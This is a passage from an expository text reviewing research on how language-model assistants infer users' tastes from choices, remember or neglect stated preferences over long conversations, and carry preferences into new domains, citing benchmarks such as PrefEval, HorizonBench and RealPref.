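A model that learns to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations might do so without forming an estimate of the user's tastes. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, including Qiu and Linzen, looked for such an estimate inside the three versions of Gemma 2 9B from the flight experiment (*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, 2026).

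The Bayesian-trained version recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true answers. The untrained version's agreement with the Assistant was near chance. The Bayesian-trained version also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and only 17% to the Assistant's last choice.

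The researchers then used probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from another model's internal activity. The probes recovered an estimate of the user's tastes from the middle layers of both trained versions, but not from the untrained version. After four rounds, the distance between this estimate and the Bayesian Assistant's, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained version and 0.40 for the version trained on true answers. Both versions formed these estimates even though their training examples contained only recommendations.

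A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also tested whether altering the model's estimate changed its recommendations. They averaged the model's internal activity across 500 examples in which the user clearly had a particular preference, such as low prices, then blended this average into the model's activity during a different conversation. If the model relies on its estimate, its recommendation should change exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would under the same altered belief. The Bayesian-trained version scored 0.77 on this test, while the version trained on true answers scored 0.52, close to chance.

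When the researchers gave the Bayesian-trained version's estimates to the other version, the other version's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61, so better estimates account for only part of the difference between the two. The researchers also fed each version's estimates into the exact scoring formula, bypassing the model's own way of choosing a flight. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose by only 0.02 for the Bayesian-trained version but by 0.09 for the other, which had been using less of the information it had.

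On this evidence, having a model of the user differs only in degree from imitating a system that has one. The Bayesian-trained version holds an estimate of the user's tastes, and changing that estimate mostly changes the advice in the right way. It is hard to see what more a model of the user would require in a task this simple. Tsvilodub and colleagues still conclude that it is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker", because its estimates are imprecise and it uses them only in part. The probes also had an easy target, four tastes on a five-point scale, whereas nobody has a list of the right quantities to look for in Ana's taste in novels.

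### Investors with known attitudes to risk

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, ran a similar test on more recent commercial models, using investments instead of flights. In their method, called "simulate, recommend, evaluate", they simulate the choices of an investor whose attitudes they have set, ask a language model to advise that investor on new decisions, and compare the advice with what the investor would ideally do.

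Each decision is a budget of 100 to divide between two assets. Only one of them will pay out, with equal chances, and their prices vary from round to round. If $x_{\max}$ is the larger of the two possible payouts and $x_{\min}$ the smaller, the investor's satisfaction is

$$U = \frac{1}{2+\beta}\,u(x_{\max}) + \frac{1+\beta}{2+\beta}\,u(x_{\min}), \qquad u(z) = \frac{z^{1-\rho}-1}{1-\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ is risk aversion, which sets how quickly extra money loses its value to the investor. The number $\beta$ is disappointment aversion. The worse result counts $1+\beta$ times as much as the better one, so they count equally at $\beta = 0$, and the worse one counts almost twice as much at $\beta = 0.9$. A negative $\beta$ describes an investor who gives the better result more weight.

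Both attitudes lead an investor to spread the money more evenly, so they are hard to tell apart. Suppose one asset costs four times as much as the other. By the formula, an investor with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$ buys 16 units of the cheaper asset for every unit of the more expensive one, and so does an investor with $\rho = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$. If the expensive asset costs only twice as much, the first investor buys four units of the cheaper asset for every unit of the expensive one, and the second buys equal amounts. An adviser has to see choices at several prices to distinguish the two attitudes.

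Kim and colleagues showed 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 of an investor's past choices to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude and asked for advice on 25 new budgets, without revealing the formula or the two numbers. They measured how far the advice was from the ideal and worked out which values of $\rho$ and $\beta$ best explained it.

For an investor with fairly typical attitudes ($\rho = 0.45$, $\beta = 0.1$), five past choices brought GPT-5's advice within about 5% of the ideal division, and 125 choices brought no further improvement. As the history grew, the risk aversion implied by the advice moved towards the true value, but the implied disappointment aversion stayed at about zero. This error matters little for this investor, because the worse result should get only a tenth more weight. But GPT-5 made the same error across most of the range of attitudes, including for investors who cared much more about bad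 results, for whom advice on insurance or savings matters most.

Gemini improved mainly with investors who were strongly averse to disappointment. Claude correctly inferred both attitudes across most of the range. The researchers also gave the same choices to three standard machine-learning methods, far simpler than a language model, and all three improved across the entire range. The choices therefore contained enough information, but GPT-5 failed to extract it.

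When given only one past choice, GPT-5 sometimes copied it. For investors with low risk aversion, it put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset at many prices. This is a bad allocation whatever the investor's attitude to risk, because both assets are equally likely to pay out.

### Real users are noisier than simulated ones

A few numbers completely describe the simulated travellers and investors, who never misclick, get bored or change their minds halfway through. Results from them may not hold for real people.

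Qiu and colleagues' own data support the doubt about noise. They asked 500 people to rate how much they cared about each feature of a flight and then to choose flights in keeping with those ratings. The choices matched the ratings only 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant and the models with Bayesian training did worse with these people than with the simulated users. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights. Untrained Gemma was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 37% for the simulated users. But the untrained models didn't improve as they saw more choices, whereas the models with Bayesian training did and ended up more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant they had learned from.

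The Bayesian Assistant's weakness here comes from its all-or-nothing rule. It discards any set of weights that conflicts with a choice, so one careless click can permanently eliminate the user's true tastes. Ana's likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 don't have this problem, because an out-of-character choice makes a hypothesis less likely without ruling it out. Economists often build in the same tolerance by making the probability of choosing option $j$ depend on its score $u_j$ relative to the others:

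$$P(j) = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_l e^{u_l}}$$

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, applied this formula to seven datasets of real people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. They compared a Bayesian program that updated after each choice with a language model that read the same choices in its prompt. The language model was never significantly better, and on some datasets it was as much as 17 points worse. So Bayesian updating doesn't depend on perfectly consistent users. The language model, Qwen3-32B, was fairly small and had its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a stronger one might do better. Only the London travel data record what people actually did, while the other six datasets record survey answers.

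The language model was also badly overconfident. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each of a user's preferences, and had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the Bayesian program could learn from choices at the normal speed. An assistant that starts out nearly certain about a user's preferences will learn very little from the user's later choices.

The objection that a few numbers can't describe a person is harder to answer. The shopping results help a little, because training on flights improved the models at shopping even though the researchers had no exact Bayesian program for that task. But each shopper was still only a list of wanted attributes. Kim and colleagues reply that their method doesn't need a formula. A firm could give a model some of a client's real choices and test whether its advice matches the others, even if the client is odd or biased.

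Scoring recommendations by whether they match a user's actual choices would test prediction, but it would also reward advice the user would regret following. If a client sells in a panic whenever the market falls and regrets it every time, a model would get full marks for advising the client to sell the next time the market falls.

### The limits of what choices reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this difficulty is general. A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how she turns those wants into choices, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Ana may want short films and choose correctly nine times in ten, or she may want long films and choose wrongly nine times in ten. Either way, the probability of each of her two choices of a short film is 0.9.

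A user's choices on a free Sunday could show whether they prefer short films or just lack time, but they can't distinguish the true account from the perverse one, because both predict the same choices on any day. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough to pick out the true account from others that would lead to seriously bad decisions, even though common sense suggests rejecting the perverse account as needlessly complicated.

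*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of information. If $R$ is what a person wants, $p$ is how she decides and $\pi$ is her behaviour, then $H(R,p) > H(\pi)$, where $H$ measures the amount of information. Behaviour alone therefore can't determine the other two. But if we assume something about how she decides, we can work out what she wants from what she does. The 0.9 in Ana's example and the Bayesian Assistant's rule that users always pick their best flight are both sensible assumptions of this kind, but they don't come from the choices themselves.

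An assistant can also get evidence by asking the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an assistant should ask a question only when the answer is likely to improve its decision enough to justify the user's time and effort. Suppose it is Sunday, and the assistant thinks it equally likely that Ana wants short films and that she had just been in a hurry. It can suggest a short film or a better long one. If she wants short films, the short one is worth 1 to her and the long one 0. If she had been in a hurry, the long one is worth 1 and the short one 0.6. Without asking, the assistant should suggest the short film, which has an expected value of 0.8. If she answers honestly, it can always suggest the film worth 1, so the question is worth asking if the time and effort of answering amount to less than 0.2 on the same scale.

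Dong and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks, including a version of the flight task with eight features. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relies on the language model's own estimate of its uncertainty. If that estimate is as overconfident as the ones Arcanjo and colleagues found, the assistant will ask too few questions.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way for users to correct the inference directly. After each choice, the user sees short statements of what the system would infer from it, and can confirm or edit them. Ana could change "likes short films" before it affected any recommendation. This depends on her knowing her own taste, and she is more likely to know what length of film she prefers than why she liked a jam.

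*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) examined cases in which people's past choices and written instructions led to different predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions significantly more often than GPT-5.4 did. The study suggests that the companies' training methods explain the difference. This is plausible, but comparing two finished models can't confirm it.

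## Ignoring preferences that were stated or have changed

An assistant can learn Ana's taste from her choices or her instructions and still ignore it when it answers her. Researchers mostly study this problem with stated preferences, because people can disagree about what a choice reveals.

Suppose Ana told her assistant "no more 900-page novels" in January. In March, she asks for something to read on a long train journey, and the assistant recommends an 1,100-page family saga. The assistant may have interpreted her remark as a complaint about one book rather than a preference. It may have identified the preference but lost it among hundreds of later messages. Or the remark may still have been in its context, and the assistant could have quoted it if asked, but didn't connect it with her new request.

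An assistant can also fail Ana by applying her stated preference for short books after it has changed. If she retires in April and writes that she is finally enjoying *War and Peace*, an assistant that still won't suggest anything over 300 pages is ignoring her current taste.

Each fault needs its own repair. A better search tool helps if the remark got lost in a long conversation. It does nothing for a model that has the remark and doesn't use it, and after Ana retires it may do harm, because it will reliably fetch what she said in January. The final reply shows only the combined result of the four abilities behind it. If $N$ means that the model notices the preference, $R$ that it retrieves it, $C$ that it connects it with the request and $A$ that it acts on it, then

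$$P(\text{followed}) = P(N)\,P(R \mid N)\,P(C \mid N,R)\,P(A \mid N,R,C)$$

A model that succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time follows only about 66% of preferences. A model that follows 7% could be bad at all four steps, or bad at one and excellent at the other three.

### PrefEval and the one-sentence reminder

PrefEval, the 2025 benchmark with the New Orleans item, was the first test of whether assistants ignore preferences that users have stated. Zhao and colleagues ran ten models on it, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The pattern in them is still the clearest evidence of where those models went wrong.

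When the request came almost immediately after the preference, the models followed about 80% of plainly stated preferences. After five turns of unrelated chat, they followed fewer than 30%. At ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, the six models that the researchers tested on every topic averaged between 10% and 17%. All of these models could read far more than 3,000 tokens at once, so the whole conversation still fit within their limits.

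The researchers then added one sentence after the request, asking the model to take the earlier discussion into account and "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference". Claude 3 Sonnet's average at ten turns rose from 13% to 99%, and that of Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 17% to 90%. Llama 3 70B was the exception, reaching only 46%, well below the smaller Llama 3 model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the strongest models of the time only on requests about restaurants while travelling, which was one of the harder topics:

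| Model (2024) | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The topic has only about 56 items, so 7% is roughly four replies and small differences are not meaningful, but a jump from 7% to 91% is too large to dismiss. At ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could evidently notice the preference, find it and write a suitable answer, since it did all of this when told to. Without that instruction, it used about one in thirteen of the preferences it could follow.

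At 300 turns, the same reminder did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro. The preference was by then some 100,000 tokens back, and the model apparently couldn't find it even when told to look. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, could still find it. Its score with a reminder stayed at 98%, but its score without one fell from 50% to 14%. A long conversation can therefore make a model unable to find a preference, or less likely to look for one it could still find.

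The reminder prompts the model to use information it already has, but it also reveals that the user has a preference and that the preference matters to this request. That is much of what an assistant should work out by itself, so the size of the jump is only a rough measure of missing initiative. The grader was also Claude 3 Sonnet, which may have graded its own replies leniently, though a manual check of 200 gradings found errors in only 5%.

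Other kinds of help were mostly worse than the plain reminder. The researchers asked models to criticise and revise their own answers, showed them five worked examples of reasoning from a preference, or ran a search that put the five most relevant earlier exchanges next to the request. For Claude 3 Sonnet the results were:

| Help given | 10 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 8% |
| Reminder | 99% | 55% |
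| Search for earlier exchanges | 92% | 70% |
| Self-criticism | 93% | 22% |
| Worked examples | 79% | 26% |

Search works better than the reminder once the preference is far back in the conversation, as expected if retrieval has become the weak step. The search prompt also included an instruction to respect any relevant preferences, so that row combines a search with a reminder. Fetching ten exchanges instead of five made it more likely that the preference was among them, but the answers did not improve. The researchers suspect that the extra exchanges distracted the model.

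The kinds of error also changed. Without help, the failures were mostly of the unaware type, as when Ana's assistant recommends a saga without mentioning its length. With help, more of them came from inventing a preference, or from acknowledging the real one and then going against it. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer because it found no preference in the conversation. A model told to follow a preference it can't find can do little except invent one or give up.

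Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to apply users' preferences without a reminder, using answers the model had given with one. The model was therefore already capable of such answers before training. The researchers used 80% of the topics for training and the rest for testing. On the unseen topics, the trained model without a reminder did better than the untrained model with search. Training on conversations with ten turns of filler also improved its performance at 70 turns.

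Noticing preferences was a separate difficulty. When the user revealed a preference only by accepting or rejecting options, Claude 3 Sonnet with a reminder at ten turns fell from 98% to 63% on diet but stayed at 100% on hotels. Some of that drop may not be the model's fault, since the researchers concede that a user's choice doesn't guarantee the preference they had in mind. *Towards Natural Personalization* studies implicit expression over longer histories.

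### Why several preferences were followed better than one

On PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues scattered extra preferences on other topics through the conversation and then asked about the first one. The more preferences they added, the more often the model followed the first. This is counterintuitive, since the extra preferences might have been expected to obscure it.

They conjecture that as preferences accumulate, a model treats them as a general constraint on its answers and so attends more closely to each one. This is plausible, because in PrefEval's usual set-up a single remark about restaurants sits among other people's chats, and nothing indicates that it should apply to later answers. A dozen such remarks show that this user states preferences and presumably expects the assistant to respect them.

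The evidence is thin, though. The experiment used Claude 3 Sonnet with the reminder switched on, so it only shows that stating other preferences helps when the model is already told to look for them. The researchers also found that the trained Mistral model paid up to about 5% more attention to the words of the preference. That fits the conjecture, but it comes from a different model and reflects the effect of training, not of adding preferences.

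If the effect is real, tests with a single preference understate how well an assistant would serve a user when it has a page of notes about them, such as a memory feature provides.

### Newer models on the same test

Results from 2026 are better, though most come from small models or from memory software that researchers attach to them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 44.7% across PrefEval's three ways of expressing a preference. They then trained it without human answers. The model produced several answers to each question, wrote checks that would favour one answer over another, and earned a reward for the answer the conversation best supported. Its average rose to 75.4%.

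A rival method, which rewards whatever answer the model gives most often, lowered the score to 41.4%. We would expect this if the model's most common answer is generic, because PrefEval's requests are designed to make generic answers wrong.

*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, on PrefEval's multiple-choice questions with 50 turns of distraction. With the whole conversation in its context, the model picked the right option for 32.4% of stated preferences and 25.9% of implicit ones. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The paper's own system reads the conversation in pieces of 4,000 tokens and keeps a compact profile of the user. It scored 89.2% on stated preferences and 69.4% on implicit ones. Some of that gain comes from training the model to manage the profile, but the model also had much less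 irrelevant text to read when it answered.

Keeping a profile of the user doesn't fully prevent an assistant from ignoring preferences. *Leto* (2026) presents a memory system that keeps the preference in a short standing description of the user. After ten turns of filler conversation, the system followed 60.5% of preferences, about 16 percentage points more than the next best system. In 19.1% of its answers, it showed no awareness of the preference, compared with 33.8% for the next best system. About half of its failures were therefore of other kinds, such as contradicting a preference or inventing one.

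The same study separates the preferences that reached the model from those the model then used. It counts a preference as having reached the model if at least 40% of its content words appear in the text the model was given. The distinction is useful, but this test is crude. If the system rewrote Ana's "no more 900-page novels" as "dislikes very long books", the test would miss the preference even though the note kept its meaning.

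We can infer little from these scores about the leading commercial assistants. OpenAI's 71.3% for ChatGPT in 2026 suggests that ChatGPT still often neglects preferences, but that figure comes from the company's own test items. An experiment on a related problem may be more informative. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) gave search agents requests, such as planning a trip, where an obvious suggestion no longer works because, for example, a museum has temporarily closed. The agents easily found such changes when the question mentioned them. When it didn't, their scores were as much as 27.5 points lower, even at high reasoning effort, and in more than half of the failures the agent had not searched directly for whether the relevant fact had changed. These changes were in the world rather than in a user's preferences, but the results show that the gap PrefEval found in 2025 between what assistants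 can do and what they do unprompted still exists.

### How the form of the test changes the score

The results depend on the format of the questions as well as on whether the model gets a reminder. At about 3,000 tokens, the six models that averaged 10% to 17% in free text chose the right option 42% to 74% of the time in multiple choice, again without a reminder. Guessing explains part of the difference, and hints in the options probably explain much of the rest.

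Across models, methods and lengths, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.73. Multiple choice is therefore reasonable for ranking models, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a model will ignore a user's preferences.

Where a preference appears also affects how often models use it, even models from 2026. *PairPref* presented the same stored preferences as a list in the system's instructions, as a block in the user's message, or as turns of conversation. In requests where the preference should have had no influence, GPT-6 Astra used it 14.7% of the time when it came from the list and 20.1% when it came from conversation. Qwen 3.8 Max's rate rose from 20.3% to 27.1%, while Claude Opus 5's hardly changed. Some models seem to be influenced more by a preference the user has stated in conversation than by the same preference in a list. A benchmark that puts preferences into the chat may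 therefore overstate how well a product applies preferences it reads from notes.

Instructions can also make models use preferences less. When *PairPref* told models to be careful about using preferences, seven of the eight used them less often in multiple choice, even where they applied. Together with the reminder experiments, this suggests that such instructions mostly change how readily a model uses preferences and do much less to help it tell which ones are relevant. A company that adds a standing reminder to stop its model from ignoring preferences should therefore expect the model to apply them more often where they don't fit, such as by opening a condolence letter with the conclusion.

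### Changes that the user announces and changes she doesn't

Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when users contradict an earlier preference. For five topics, they had the user state a preference in a 100-turn conversation and later state the opposite, then checked whether the model followed the later one. It did so more often than when the earlier preference was unrelated or when there was none. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that models can track a changing preference.

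That reading is generous, because a model could pass by following the most recent statement without detecting that the user had changed her mind. But when a user announces a change, following the most recent statement is usually the right policy. If Ana writes "I've come round to long novels", the assistant can recommend them without understanding why her taste changed.

People often mention a new job, a baby or a diagnosis without saying how it has changed their preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such cases. Software records each simulated user's preferences and how they depend on one another, so that a change of diet, for example, can alter which restaurants the user wants. Occasionally, a life event changes between two and five preferences at once. The user mentions the event in conversation but never states the new preferences. Later, the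 model must choose among five replies, one of which fits the user's preferences from before the event.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users. Each question comes with six months of conversation, about 163,000 tokens on average. Of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% that guessing would give.

When models got changed preferences wrong, they picked the outdated reply in 38% of their mistakes on average, compared with the 25% expected if they had erred at random. All 25 models were above 25%. The share rose to 48% with a shorter history, in which at most two weeks separated the preference from the question. Li and colleagues conclude that the models find the old preference but fail to revise it. They also point out that a search tool that fetches the user's latest statement on a subject would return the outdated one.

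They go further and call the failure to track changes the main bottleneck, but their own figures don't support this. The models averaged 29% on preferences that had never changed and 26% on those that had, so they failed most questions even when there was no change to track.

Li and colleagues attribute the scores below chance (20%) to the pull of outdated replies, but the way they selected questions probably accounts for some of these low scores. To make sure that nobody could answer without the history, they kept only questions that five language models had all got wrong without seeing it. A model that ignored the history and tended to choose the same answers as those five would therefore score close to zero, not 20%. When the researchers also included questions that only three or four of the five had got wrong, the average score rose by 12 points.

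People found the questions hard as well. Three annotators judged each of about 900 questions, and their majority vote matched the official answer only 56% to 64% of the time. One published example suggests why. Mei Ling Chen, a simulated restaurant owner, asks for comfort after a break-up in September and says she likes stories and imagery. A fire then damages her restaurant, she wins a heritage award, and she announces a run for city council. In response to these events, the software changes her recorded preference from storytelling to step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The official answer still uses imagery: it tells her to picture the Liberty Bell and gives her a line to repeat. The outdated answer tells her a story about an advocate walking past shuttered shops.

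The story is a defensible choice. Running for office makes someone somewhat more likely to want action plans, but many candidates like stories, and the official answer also relies on an image. An event like this changes how likely the old preference and several possible new ones are, but it rarely shows which one the user now has. The figures on outdated replies are good evidence that models tend to favor earlier information, but the overall scores are weaker evidence that models fail to infer what an attentive person would have understood.

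### When silence might be right

People change, and an assistant can't see most of the changes, so one that quietly drops an old remark may be treating the user as she is now. This is right for some remarks. "Nothing sad tonight" should no longer apply by the weekend, and an assistant that never brings it up again hasn't neglected a preference.

The possibility that a preference has changed does not excuse models' scores on PrefEval, because ten turns of chat about other subjects give no reason to think that someone has started to like jazz. This defence also predicts that models will drop preferences most often when those preferences have become doubtful, but in tests on changed preferences, models kept applying old ones. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that, averaged across eight models, 83% of replies mainly acted on the user's preference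 when it was established, 59% when it was uncertain and 52% when it had been revised. The models relied on doubtful preferences less, but still far too often. After a revision, the most common fault that human annotators found was continuing to act on a preference the user had since contradicted.

Age alone is also a weaker reason for dropping a preference than it may seem. Suppose that a taste like Ana's has a 2% chance of lapsing in any month. After a year it still holds with probability $0.98^{12} \approx 0.78$. Let $q$ be that probability when she next asks for a book. If she still dislikes long novels, a short one is worth 1 to her and a long one 0. If she has moved on, the long one is worth 1, but she would still enjoy the short one, say at 0.8. The long novel is the better suggestion only if

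$$1 - q > q + 0.8(1 - q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < \tfrac{1}{6}$$

At 2% a month, that takes more than seven years. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is general. A negative preference leaves many good options open, so respecting it for too long usually does little harm. The case for continuing to respect an allergy is even stronger, because wrongly dropping it would do much more harm.

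A life event can lower $q$ more in a day than seven years of silence would. Ana's retirement might bring it down to a half, and her message about *War and Peace* might lower it further. Even at a half, the short book is the better choice by this calculation. A quick question is better still, because either answer lets the assistant choose the book worth 1. Or the assistant can suggest a short novel and mention that it is going by what she said in January. That takes her a few seconds to read and gives her a chance to correct the assistant, which she wouldn't have if it silently dropped the preference.

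Models rarely ask the user about a preference, even after it has been revised. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, asking the user was the main strategy in 7% of replies when the preference was established and 21% when it had been revised. After a revision, only Claude Opus 4.7 asked more often than it acted on the preference (36% versus 34%).

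## Carrying a taste into a new domain

In the tests of neglect, the user had always told the assistant something about the subject of her request, even if she later changed her mind. But users often ask about subjects they have never discussed with the assistant. After months of talking about novels, for example, Ana asks for a podcast for the train, and a week later she asks where to go on holiday.

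Preference generalisation means using a preference shown in one area to predict what a user would want in an area she has never discussed. People do this when they buy a present for a friend. An assistant that can't do it has to offer her the same podcasts and holidays as everyone else until she reacts to a few.

### Ana asks for a podcast, then a holiday

The argument that an assistant can generalise a taste has four premises:

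1. The user has a reason for her taste.
2. Her remark reveals the reason.
3. The reason also applies in the new domain.
4. The assistant can find options there that satisfy it.

All four hold fairly well for Ana's refusal to buy cosmetics tested on animals. Her remark includes her reason, manufacturers also test some cleaning products on animals, and labels identify some of the brands that don't.

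"No more 900-page novels" is harder. Some tastes have no reason that could carry over, such as a dislike of the flavour of coriander. Ana's dislike of very long novels probably does have one, but she hasn't said what it is, and different reasons lead to different advice:

| Possible reason | What follows for a podcast | What follows for a holiday |
|---|---|---|
| She reads for ten minutes at a time and loses track of the characters | Self-contained episodes, not a 40-part serial | Nothing |
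| Slow plots bore her | Brisk storytelling, at any length | Very little, since a quiet week by the sea has no plot |
| She reads on paper, and heavy books are a nuisance on the train | Nothing | Perhaps a light guidebook |

An assistant that applied Ana's preference for short books elsewhere without considering the reason for it would suggest a short podcast, which might suit her by luck, and a short holiday, which would make little sense. More remarks from her would help it choose between the possible reasons, by the same kind of updating as with her films. If she also gave up on a television series because it had too many characters, the weight of the books would look like a poor explanation.

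Even when a reason for liking something applies in the new domain, it may not matter much there. Suppose Ana loved the Japanese detective story because of its setting. A trip to Kyoto would fit, but her choice of holiday will also depend on the fare, the weather and who is coming with her, which matter far less when she chooses a book. Some reasons are also hard to search for. Podcast directories list running times, so short episodes are easy to find, but they don't show whether a listener has a fair chance of solving the case before the end.

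We can estimate what the guess is worth. Let $t$ be the chance that all four premises hold, $s$ the chance that Ana likes the suggestion if they do, $w$ the chance that she likes it if they don't, and $b$ the chance that she would like a generic suggestion. Generalising is worthwhile if

$$t\,s + (1-t)\,w > b$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.9, $b$ is 0.5, and a mistaken guess does no worse than a generic one, so $w$ is also 0.5. With $t$ at 0.4 for the podcast and 0.1 for the holiday, Ana has a 66% chance of liking the podcast and a 54% chance of liking the holiday. Both beat the generic suggestion. But a mistaken guess can easily be worse than a popular choice. If $w$ is 0.3, the podcast is still slightly better than the generic suggestion, at 54%, but the holiday falls to 36%, and the assistant would have done better to ignore the novels. These numbers are invented, but a weak guess about an expensive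 decision clearly needs more support than one about a podcast.

### RealPref's hundred users

*Towards Natural Personalization* tests this kind of inference directly with a benchmark called RealPref. The researchers had GPT-4.1 create 100 fictional users, each from a one-line description, such as a fan of the singer Tink who runs a music review blog. Each user has ten original preferences, which come up in conversation, and three generalised preferences, which never do, for a total of 1,300 preferences. GPT-4.1 had to give each preference an underlying reason, which rules out tastes that have none, like the dislike of coriander. It also had to avoid preferences that a model could guess from common sense.

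The original preferences appear in four forms. For a user who finds gyms monotonous and would rather dance, they look like this:

- **Direct statement.** She says so in one message.
- **Contextual mention.** She says so in the course of a conversation about something related.
- **Stylistic expression.** She never uses a word like "prefer", but wonders how people "drag themselves onto a treadmill" every day.
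- **Experience feedback.** In one conversation she plans to try the gym. In a later one she has joined a flash mob and enjoyed it more than any gym session. Neither conversation is supposed to be enough by itself.

The researchers varied the length of the history from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens by adding unrelated chat. In the main experiments, the models wrote free-text replies, and an LLM judge scored each reply from one to five, separately for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general usefulness.

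Scores fell as the preferences became less explicit. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did significantly worse with a contextual mention than with a direct statement, and significantly worse still with either implicit form. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best with direct statements but showed no consistent difference among the other three forms. For Llama 3.3 70B and the larger Qwen3 model, none of the comparisons was significant on all three ratings. The researchers suspect that such models were hardly using preferences at all, so how the user expressed them made little difference.

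The implicit remarks did contain enough information to infer the preferences. When people saw only the relevant conversation and chose among four answers, they were right 98% of the time for stylistic expression and 96% for experience feedback. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models, did about as well when it also had the relevant passage and a list of answers to choose from.

Longer histories lowered the scores too. The two GPT-5 models got significantly worse with each increase in length from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They got worse again when the total stayed at 142,000 but most of the unrelated chat came after the user's last personal remark, so how far back the remarks are matters as well as the total length.

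Good notes seem to prevent some of this loss. In a small experiment, the researchers gave the larger Qwen3 model either the five most similar earlier exchanges or notes from Mem0, a program that extracts and combines facts about the user. For direct statements, the model's awareness scores were almost the same, at 4.45 out of 5 with the exchanges and 4.48 with the notes. For experience feedback, it scored 3.70 with the exchanges and 4.29 with the notes, probably because Mem0 had already done part of the inference by combining remarks from several conversations before the user asked anything.

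### What counts as a fair generalisation

GPT-4.1 had to base the generalised preferences on several of the user's original ones, keep the same underlying reason and stay in a neighbouring domain. For example, someone who wants bullet points in work emails might also want an outline for a meeting summary, but concluding that he is impatient and answering him bluntly in casual chat would go too far. The instructions also forbade stereotypes.

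These rules are sensible, but the published examples don't always follow them. GPT-4.1's instructions contain a longer, weaker version of the earlier example about eco-friendly cosmetics and cleaning products. In it, the user prefers home-cooked food for health and quality, hikes because she values time in nature, and refuses cosmetics tested on animals. The researchers call it rational to infer that she prefers natural, eco-friendly cleaning products as part of a "holistic and nature-oriented lifestyle". But she has given three separate reasons, and none of them is about pollution. The lifestyle describes a type of person. Many people fit it, but many others refuse cosmetics tested on animals and still clean with bleach.

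Another example starts with a woman who seeks out street food, stays in quirky hotels and experiments with make-up, and ends with her disliking blockbuster films. A taste for street food doesn't obviously predict a taste in films, and she might love both street food and blockbusters.

The researchers checked the generalised preferences by hand. A checker who hadn't seen the official answer read the user's original preferences and picked the option that seemed to suit her, and only items that passed stayed in the benchmark. This confirms that the inferences look reasonable to other people, but it can't show that someone with the original tastes would also have the inferred ones, because the user isn't a real person who could be asked.

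Every model did worse on these questions than on the original preferences. The researchers then added a reminder much like PrefEval's. With the reminder, the two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher on generalised preferences than they had on the original ones without it. Failing to use preferences unprompted apparently hurt these models' scores more than the change of domain did.

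The reminder also helped GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, but their scores stayed below their unprompted scores on the original preferences. Both models were already using preferences fairly often, so more of their remaining difficulty probably comes from generalising. This is uncertain because the test used only experience feedback, the least explicit of the four forms. A model had to infer several original preferences from scattered stories before it could identify what they had in common. Repeating the test with direct statements would show how much of the drop comes from failing to identify a taste and how much from failing to carry it over.

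### Grundy and the shortcut through stereotypes

An assistant can recommend what similar people tend to like instead of looking for the reason behind a user's preference. Elaine Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) describes Grundy, a program she built to recommend novels this way. Grundy asked users to describe themselves in a few words, and a word could activate a stereotype, which Rich defined as a collection of traits that often occur together. "Athletic", for example, activated a stereotype that included a taste for thrills, a tolerance for violence and a dislike of romance.

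Grundy attached a confidence rating to each of these guesses and revised its model of the user when she turned down a book and explained why. Rich found that people liked Grundy's suggestions more often than books chosen at random.

The method is appealing because one word lets the program make a dozen guesses about a new user. But random choice is an easy standard to beat, and a list of popular novels would probably have beaten it too. Grundy would have recommended thrillers to a keen runner who loves romances, because the word "athletic" doesn't indicate that preference. It could have detected the error only after making a bad recommendation.

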